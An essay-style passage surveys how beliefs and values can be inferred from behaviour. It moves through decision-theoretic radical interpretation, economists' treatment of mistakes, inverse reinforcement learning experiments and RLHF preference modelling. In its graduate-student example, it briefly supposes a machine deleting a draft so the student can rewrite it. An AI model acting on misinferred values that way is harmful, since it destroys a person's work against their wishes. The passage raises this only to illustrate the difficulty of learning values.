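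### An interpreter who knows every physical truth

Philosophers have considered an even better-informed observer, one who knows every physical truth about a person. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether such an observer could deduce what a woman called Karla believes and wants. They focus on the method they consider most promising, which relies on decision theory.

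The interpreter first works out Karla's preferences from her choices. A *representation theorem* then shows that if her preferences satisfy certain conditions, she can be described as maximizing expected utility, with some probabilities as her degrees of belief and some utilities as the strengths of her desires. The interpreter already assumes much more than Alice's observers were allowed to, because he assumes that Karla chooses what she prefers. That assumption rules out a sign-flipped Karla.

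Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the method still fails, because every existing version leaves her beliefs and desires underdetermined, applies only to idealized agents, or needs information that the interpreter cannot get.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version requires fairly little of Karla's preferences. They are compatible with different beliefs because they fix only the product of probability and utility for each possibility. Suppose, for example, that she cares about tomorrow's weather and we have two accounts of her.

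| Tomorrow's weather | Probability, account 1 | Utility, account 1 | Probability, account 2 | Utility, account 2 | Product on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | +2 | 45% | +4/3 | +0.6 |
| Cloud | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 30% | −2 | 15% | −4 | −0.6 |

To find how much Karla would welcome the news that it will either snow or be cloudy, we add the two products and divide by the combined probability. This gives 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, on the first account and 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71, on the second. On both accounts, she ranks this news below "it will snow" and above "it will be cloudy". Every other comparison she could make among these possibilities also comes out the same on both. But she thinks snow is less likely than cloud on the first account and more likely on the second, where she also minds rain twice as much.

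Other versions produce a single answer by requiring more of Karla. Leonard Savage's theorem requires her to have preferences about actions that lead to the same result whatever happens. One such action would have to turn out the same whether a meteorite wiped out humanity or humanity lasted another 200,000 years. No such action is possible, and Karla may have no preference about it. Later mathematicians reduced the number of these actions the theorem needs to two, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. Ordinary people would have no beliefs if having beliefs required such preferences.

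Extra information can also determine the answer. James Joyce adds a ranking of which propositions Karla is more confident about, but that is part of what the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might be happier to learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no choice of meals would reveal how she ranks the two "if" statements.

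Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim to have ruled out every possible decision theory, though they think it would be foolhardy to hope for a better one. The interpreter in their argument knows even the state of every neuron, but uses only facts about what Karla would choose. The trilemma is therefore a problem for inferring beliefs and desires from choices, and it leaves open what someone could learn from the rest of the physical facts.

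### Elliott's defense of Lewis, and his criticism

Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) makes a similar complaint. The trilemma was aimed partly at David Lewis, but Elliott argues that Lewis never relied on representation theorems. Lewis thought of beliefs and desires as inner states that we identify by their typical causes and effects, and he didn't expect anyone's choices to determine them. He also didn't require people to be ideally rational, only rational enough for everyday psychology to be roughly true of them.

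Elliott also doubts that we can infer preferences from choices. Karl is cycling along a path when another cyclist comes toward him in the same lane. He would rather change lanes than keep going, and rather keep going than stop. On the usual view, we could confirm the second preference by removing the option of changing lanes and seeing what he does. But if Karl discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. Removing the option would have changed his beliefs, so his choice wouldn't show what he preferred before.

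Elliott emphasizes how people would respond to different evidence, rather than such choices. A man may be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never sees them. This is a good account of fear, but it doesn't help with Alice, whose policy already includes what she would do in such cases. In an earlier draft, *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021), Elliott agrees with Lewis that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires. Lewis's principles about which desires are reasonable provide the additional help by excluding, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

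Elliott criticizes how Lewis matches mental states to brain states. Lewis thought that a brain state is pain if it does what pain does in all but a few members of a population. This allows a paralyzed man to be in pain without wincing. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott argues that it also allows nearly any other match between mental states and brain states.

He imagines six mice, three of which behave in one way (call it bold) and three in another (call it timid). Each mouse has five neurons of two types, and the bold-acting mice are those with a majority of the first type. The natural conclusion is that the three bold-acting mice are in a bold state of mind and the other three are in a timid one. But if "few exceptions" means at most one exception of each kind, we can also count one of the bold-acting mice as a timid mouse behaving oddly, or one of the timid-acting mice as a bold mouse behaving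 oddly, or both. That gives 16 permissible ways to divide the mice, and each mouse is reclassified in four of them. On Lewis's theory, all 16 fit perfectly, so there is no fact about which state any of the mice is in.

The problem gets worse in a large population, because one person makes little difference to what is typical. Elliott calculates that replacing one man in Los Angeles with a man two feet taller would raise the average height there by about 150 nanometers. Similarly, we can start with the brain state that typically goes with wanting to be healthy and define a new state that is the same except that it excludes Alice. The new state is just as typical of people who want to be healthy, so Lewis's theory gives no reason to prefer the old one. Elliott concludes that we could interpret anyone as having any coherent set of beliefs and desires.

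One remedy, preferring the match with the fewest exceptions, would imply that a paralyzed man who never winces is not in pain, which is the result Lewis wanted to avoid. Another would be to prefer natural groupings, such as "has mostly neurons of the first type", to artificial ones that exclude Alice by name. Elliott finds this more promising, but he notes that brains can rewire themselves after an injury, so even ordinary vision may not correspond to one natural brain state in everybody. It is also hard to say what makes a grouping natural. Elliott mentions a third possibility, that a state might need to have a certain *function*, and not merely behave in a typical way, which would make evolutionary history relevant.

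Elliott doesn't think any of this is a reason to give up Lewis's general approach. "In this brain state unless she is Alice" is the same kind of concept as "grue", and scientists also have to assume that some groupings are natural before they can generalize from the emeralds they have observed. This part of the difficulty with brains also arises in science, so in this respect the gap between behavior and values may be no worse. The sign-flipped reading is different because it remains after everyone has agreed on how to classify brain states.

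### Desires compared with electrons and temperatures

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List also oppose the economists' habit of inferring preferences only from choices. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), they argue that beliefs and preferences are real mental states, on a par with electrons and electromagnetic fields. Physicists don't observe electrons directly, but believe in them because their best theories use them to explain what they do observe. Dietrich and List argue that if the best explanations of human behavior use beliefs and desires, we should believe in those for the same reason.

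Dietrich and List treat behavior as evidence about the mind, distinct from the mind itself. Economists therefore have no reason to rely only on choices, and can also use what people say or what happens in their brains. But Dietrich and List don't want to replace desires with brain processes. A desire could be part of a good explanation even if no single group of cells corresponded to it, which answers the worry that preferences can't be found in the brain.

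This is the strongest case for treating Alice's values as an ordinary scientific subject. Opponents reply that each new kind of evidence needs an assumption to link it to her values. Her words are evidence of what she values only if she is sincere and correct, and strong activity in her brain cells is evidence only if it is a sign of desire.

But all measurement needs links of this kind. A thermometer measures temperature only if the liquid in it expands in a known way as it gets warmer, and to check that directly, one would already need to know the temperature. If a mercury and an alcohol thermometer have evenly spaced degrees and agree in ice and in warm water, they still disagree slightly at temperatures in between. Physicists still learned to measure temperature, by comparing many instruments and developing a theory of heat that explained why some were better than others.

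Elliott borrows a comparison with temperature from Lewis. We use numbers to keep track of how hot things are, and we use descriptions like "wants to be healthy" to keep track of the causes and effects of people's inner states. In both cases, more than one scheme works until we settle some fixed points. For temperature, these are the zero point and the size of a degree. For desires, Lewis's principles about what is reasonable to want play a similar role.

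The history of thermometers even includes a sign flip. Anders Celsius originally put 0 at the boiling point of water and 100 at the freezing point, so his numbers went down as things got hotter. Anyone who knew the scale could still use it to tell which of two baths was hotter.

The more kinds of evidence we consider, the more plausible it becomes that the sign-flipped Alice is only a relabeling, like Celsius's scale. Suppose she has a state that moves her toward healthy food. She calls it a desire, she feels relieved when she acts on it, and it exists because it helped her ancestors survive. Someone who says it is really a dread must also reinterpret her words, her relief and the state's evolutionary origin. If a desire is whatever plays this role in our best theory of people, as Dietrich and List's view suggests, then the state is a desire, and calling it a dread only changes the word.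 In that case, the assumptions that rule out this rival are no stranger than the ones we rely on when we use a thermometer.

The photographs on the menu are a harder case because the evidence conflicts. Alice says she would rather not have the dessert, her appetite pulls her toward it, and evolution may explain both her appetite and her concern for her health. When thermometers gave different readings, physicists could ask which of them fitted better into a theory of heat. A theory of Alice's brain might describe in perfect detail her concern for her health, her appetite and how one overrides the other, but two people who accepted it could still disagree about whether the appetite is one of her values or an obstacle to them.

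## Whether the added assumptions can be tested

If two people know everything about Alice's brain and still disagree about whether her appetite for dessert is one of her values, at least one of them is adding an assumption to those facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone.

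Scientists also need assumptions that they cannot deduce. They can discover a mistake about bread when a loaf turns out badly, but if we misjudge which of Alice's choices are lapses, we may never make a wrong prediction as a result.

Many assumptions about people combine a claim that can be tested by observation with one that cannot. A restaurant could test in a few weeks whether people order more dessert when the menu has photographs, but its sales figures could not confirm that people didn't really want the extra desserts.

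*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume that people underestimate how long tasks take, we will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. If we assume that people care too much about immediate rewards, we might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine that drew the second conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

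### An experiment in which good predictions came with bad values

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether a program could learn people's biases from data, so that researchers would not have to specify them. They used simulated people, whose true rewards they knew because they had written them. The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One kind planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, prone to temptation, or wrong about how reliably their moves would work. Each kind also had a noisy version, which made twelve kinds in total.

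Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn both the planner and the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar grids, but pointed out that this does not rule out the sign-flipped pair, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations and had it infer the rewards for the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, which built in the assumption that people are nearly rational. They also tested the network without this initial training.

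They scored each method by planning the best route according to the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward that route collected. They also checked how often the method predicted the demonstrator's next move in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the demonstrator who planned perfectly.

| Method | Share of the possible reward collected | Moves predicted correctly |
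|---|---|---|
| Exact model of a near-perfect planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network with the head start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network without the head start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Ranking the three methods by their predictions would have put them in exactly the wrong order. This is partly because a grid often offers several equally good moves, so a method can correctly identify where someone is going and still predict the wrong step. But the network without the head start could also use the numbers it treated as rewards in any way that improved its predictions, because its training didn't require high numbers to mark squares the demonstrator wanted to reach.

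Across all twelve kinds of demonstrator, the network with known rewards collected 89.5% of the possible reward on average, and the one with the head start collected 86.4%. Networks that assumed a perfect planner collected 67.0%, and those that assumed a randomly erring one collected 79.7%. So learning the biases helped, once somebody had supplied an assumption. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because replacing an exact model of planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

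*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already described the danger with the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking well and still not identify what the person values.

The experiment also shows how we can use one normative assumption to test another. If we know what people want in 7,000 cases, we can check whether they are nearly rational in those cases. Shah and colleagues knew the rewards because they had made them up. With real people, somebody would have to judge what each person wanted, and that judgment would require its own assumptions.

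Scientific tests depend on further assumptions too, as Duhem pointed out with the experiment on polarized light. But physicists' combined assumptions make predictions that can fail. If we reverse every assumption about what Alice wants and how she pursues it, the combined assumptions still predict the same behavior.

### What people's agreement shows

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes those others make, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If behavior and a preference for simplicity are not enough to determine what someone values, then people who agree about it must share some further assumptions.

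This is a good argument that people share assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Two clocks from the same factory can agree because they have the same fault. Astronomers agree about where Neptune is partly because they have observed it there. People who agree that Alice wants to be healthy may be responding to a fact about her, or they may only interpret behavior in similar ways.

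Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that people do not learn these assumptions from observation. They are right if they mean that nobody can deduce the assumptions from behavior. But a child can pick them up from other people's comments, for example when a parent explains that his sister hit him only because she was tired. What he learns this way may depend on where he grows up. Joan Miller's 1984 study, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, traced the differences to each culture's conception of a person, not to differences in information or experience. Differences in information would tend to disappear as people learned more, but there is less reason to expect different ideas about what a person is to disappear.

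Evans and colleagues provide some evidence of how far people agree. They wrote a program to infer the preferences of a simulated walker choosing between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The program allowed for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open, and for temptation. It modeled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1 and *d* is in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 versus 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (about 3.4 versus 3.2). A walker who discounts this way may set out for the café but stop for donuts on the way. One who foresees the temptation may take a longer route that avoids the donut store.

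To make inference possible, Evans and colleagues assumed that every walker either resisted such reversals, failed to foresee them, or foresaw them and planned around them. They also assumed that walkers choose at random or favor better options, which excludes a walker who favors worse ones. In one test, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A version that ignored temptation gave donuts as the walker's preference.

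Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% of whom thought the walker preferred the café. The program's answer was close to people's overall answer, but the people were almost evenly divided. In another experiment, 120 people saw trips suggesting that the walker liked the café best, then rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for a detour or a stop for donuts. So people may agree that someone gave in to temptation once they agree about what that person wants, but disagree when they have to work out both together.

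Evans and colleagues tested their program against human judgment, and they listed finding alternatives to that standard as a priority. Passing such a test shows that a program has captured some of the assumptions people share, but not that those assumptions are correct.

Armstrong describes programmers who want to remove clickbait from a social media feed. They collect some examples, train a neural network to recognize similar posts, correct its mistakes, and repeat. They could use the same procedure to find photographs of dogs, but whether a photograph shows a dog doesn't depend on what the viewer wants. Clickbait is, roughly, something people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see, so the programmers are judging other people's preferences every time they label a post.

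Armstrong thinks it is largely reasonable for programmers to rely on their own judgment here, because people's assumptions are so similar and for now there may be no other easy way. But he wants them to know they are doing it. A programmer who thinks she is fixing a bug may be adding her own opinion, which may differ from the users' opinions and may no longer fit when new kinds of posts appear.

### How economists infer mistakes and preferences together

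Economists who use revealed preference have long faced a version of this problem. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even if people were perfectly rational, their choices alone would not show what makes them better off. A woman who always chooses cake over a painful early death might still be happiest if death were her only option, because she dislikes having a way to avoid it. Offering her a choice between having options and having none would not test this, since that choice also gives her a way to avoid death. No choice she makes can refute this possibility, so everyone dismisses it on the basis of common sense.

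Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that economists already make assumptions that choices cannot test, and might as well make ones that allow for mistakes. Their example is a woman who bets on a fair coin. They assume that how much she values money doesn't depend on how the coin lands. In the table, the first number is what a bet pays in dollars if the next flip is heads, and the second is what it pays if tails.

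| Flips she has just seen | Bet she takes | Bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | (85, 120) | (120, 90) |
| Three tails | (120, 85) | (90, 120) |
| None | (120, 90) | (85, 120) |
| None | (90, 120) | (120, 85) |

After three heads, she turns down a bet with the same top prize and a better consolation prize. Let *p* be the probability she gives to tails, and let *u* measure how much she values an amount of money. If she takes the bet with the higher expected value by her own lights, then

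p[u(120) − u(90)] ≥ (1 − p)[u(120) − u(85)].

She prefers $90 to $85, so the second bracket is larger than the first, and the inequality can hold only if *p* is more than 1/2. So she must think tails is more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. After three tails, she thinks heads is more likely. This is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a result is due because it hasn't come up for a while.

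Once we know about this mistake, we can use it to learn what she likes. Suppose that after three heads she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and chooses one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she considers more likely, so she must like oranges better. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that her behavior reveals this preference even though her mistaken belief keeps her from acting on it well.

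An economist who insisted that a gambler was rational could reproduce all her bets by supposing that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails. Kőszegi and Rabin call this a "replicator model". Depending on what else we assume, it can lead to the same conclusions about her welfare as the gambler's fallacy or to the opposite ones. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it is a general theory that predicts new bets, while the replicator model has to add a new taste for each one. Scientists give similar reasons for preferring one theory to another. But these reasons support the gambler's fallacy only if we already assume that she wants to win. The theory that she wants to lose and keeps failing is equally general and predicts the same bets.

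Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, extend the method to mistakes people make about themselves. Before someone chooses between exercise and television, economists offer her a small payment that she can attach to either one. She attaches it to exercise, then watches television. This reveals a mistaken belief only if two conditions hold. The payment must be too small to change what she does, which economists can check by experiment. She must also prefer money attached to the option she ends up choosing over money attached to the other. Kőszegi and Rabin think the second condition holds for every familiar kind of preference, but they do not claim that her actions can test it.

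Kőszegi and Rabin also give a case in which knowing that someone made a mistake doesn't settle what to do about it. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics and would choose that now, but during labor she asks for them. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may have understood the pain but lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case it would be better to hold her to it. They suggest looking for predictions on which the two theories differ, as economists do in other disputes.

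For example, somebody could ask her during labor what she would want for another birth years later. If people assume that they will always feel as they do now, we would expect her to want anesthetics for that birth too. If her problem is self-control, we would expect her to still plan to do without them. Her answer would be good evidence about which kind of lapse it was. But even if it pointed to self-control, we would still have to decide that plans made in comfort count for more than requests made in pain.

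### Deciding which choices to count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, discuss disagreements like this one. Some people trust the choice made in advance because it is free of temptation, while others trust the choice made at the time because the person fully appreciates what is at stake only then. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy", and they don't try to infer what the person really wants. They count one option as better for someone than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

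We can't reach a verdict about Alice's dessert on this standard, because she orders it when she sees photographs and declines it when the waiter recites the menu. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to go further by discarding choices that people made without understanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain are often injured because they look only to the left when they step into the road, even though they know that cars come from the right. We don't conclude that they wanted to be hit, so we ignore that choice and look at what the same people do when they notice the traffic.

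To decide which choices to discard, Bernheim and Rangel use evidence other than choices, such as brain scans or a test of what someone knew. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated drug use damages a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards. They therefore discard choices addicts make in the presence of those cues. If photographs of food had a similar effect on Alice, her order at the restaurant would not count, and her other choices would favor declining dessert.

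Neuroscientists can test whether the photographs have that effect, and psychologists can test whether a pedestrian saw the car. But no experiment can test the assumption that the choices people make when they correctly understand their options are a good guide to what is best for them. Someone who thought that Alice always acts against her wishes could accept every brain scan and still conclude that her best-informed choices are the worst for her.

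According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, defining welfare by choice avoids "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's underlying objectives. It does, but it still makes the normative assumption that people's choices should be respected. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) argues that economists should not presuppose that people have "true preferences". He thinks people probably combine the many aspects of their experience into an overall judgment only when they need one, for instance to make a choice. On that view, the diner may not have formed an overall judgment of the dessert until the waiter arrived.

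Another approach is to let people decide which of their choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and if a choice broke a principle they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the principle. In Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*, a researcher recalls participants explaining, "this is a good principle and I don't want to violate it."

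The participants in the experiment could have kept their choices and given up the principles, which would have counted against calling the choices mistakes. So the experiment tests an assumption about error, at least for people who accept that second thoughts are better than first ones. It is also better evidence than the changes of mind Slovic and Tversky saw over Allais's gambles, because those came after the psychologists had argued for one of the answers.

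### Training people to fit the assumption

AI companies now have to make such assumptions routinely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs and a program infers a reward function from their answers. The program relies on a model of how people's values determine their comparisons. If that model is wrong, the program can learn the wrong reward function even when people answer honestly.

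In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried changing the people instead of the model. Participants watched short clips of a simple game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

Suppose two vans start ten moves from the destination. After three moves, one has collected two coins but is 13 moves away, while the other has collected nothing and is seven moves away. The first van has scored −1 so far and the second −3, so someone who compares points earned during the clip will prefer the first. But if there are no other coins, the first van can finish with at most 36 points and the second with 40, so someone who compares the quality of the driving will prefer the second. Because both vans made three moves, a program built on the assumption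 that people compare points will infer from a preference for the second van that people dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught every participant the scoring rules, which served as the true reward function. In groups of about 40, showing people each clip's points or its regret compared with the best possible driving moved their answers toward the corresponding model. In groups of ten, training people to calculate one of these quantities also moved their answers toward the corresponding model. When the trained participants moved on to a different game, those who had learned to compare points still did so, but training in regret had no measurable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it was too tiring.

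Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people toward comparing points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no statistically significant difference. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one way of comparing clips moved people significantly toward a different one.

When people's answers agreed better with the model, the program usually learned better reward functions. But people who had been taught to compare points in the original game did so more consistently, and the program still learned worse reward functions from their answers than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that remains when a program is given only comparisons of points. So even a correct assumption about how people answer may not be enough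 to learn a good reward function.

These experiments show that researchers can test a model of how people choose, and make it more accurate, when they know what people are trying to achieve. The researchers knew this because they had given the participants scoring rules to follow. A company that asks people which of two chatbot answers is better has no such rules to check against. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments when they believed their answers would train an AI system. They also cite 2025 work by Buyl and colleagues in which different people applied the same principles differently. An interface that makes everyone answer the same way would hide such differences without showing whose answers were right.

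### How few assumptions might be enough

Despite their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient, and the experiments with simulated people give that hope some support. Shah and colleagues had to assume only that the demonstrators planned consistently and were nearly rational, and the network learned much of the rest. For yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can learn exactly how someone weighs one kind of error against another, without assuming that the person decides optimally. Some assumption is still needed to rule out the sign-flipped pair.

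Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix how small an assumption might be. A poker player with a very strong hand has to decide whether to fold or call her opponent's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. If she calls, she may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to lose and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand.

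Her action fits both explanations, but suppose she is a program that we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from her opponent's behavior and calls if it is below one half. We could tell which version she was by reading a few lines of code, if the part labeled as her chance of winning really represents that. This assumption is much shorter than a list of human biases, but the parts of a brain are not labeled.

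Armstrong guesses that machines will probably need only a few assumptions to learn human values from the large amount of data people produce, though maybe more than some optimists expect. He worries that because people produce most of this data for others who already share the assumptions, they have little reason to write them down. A restaurant's records would list every dessert Alice had ordered there, but not which orders were mistakes.
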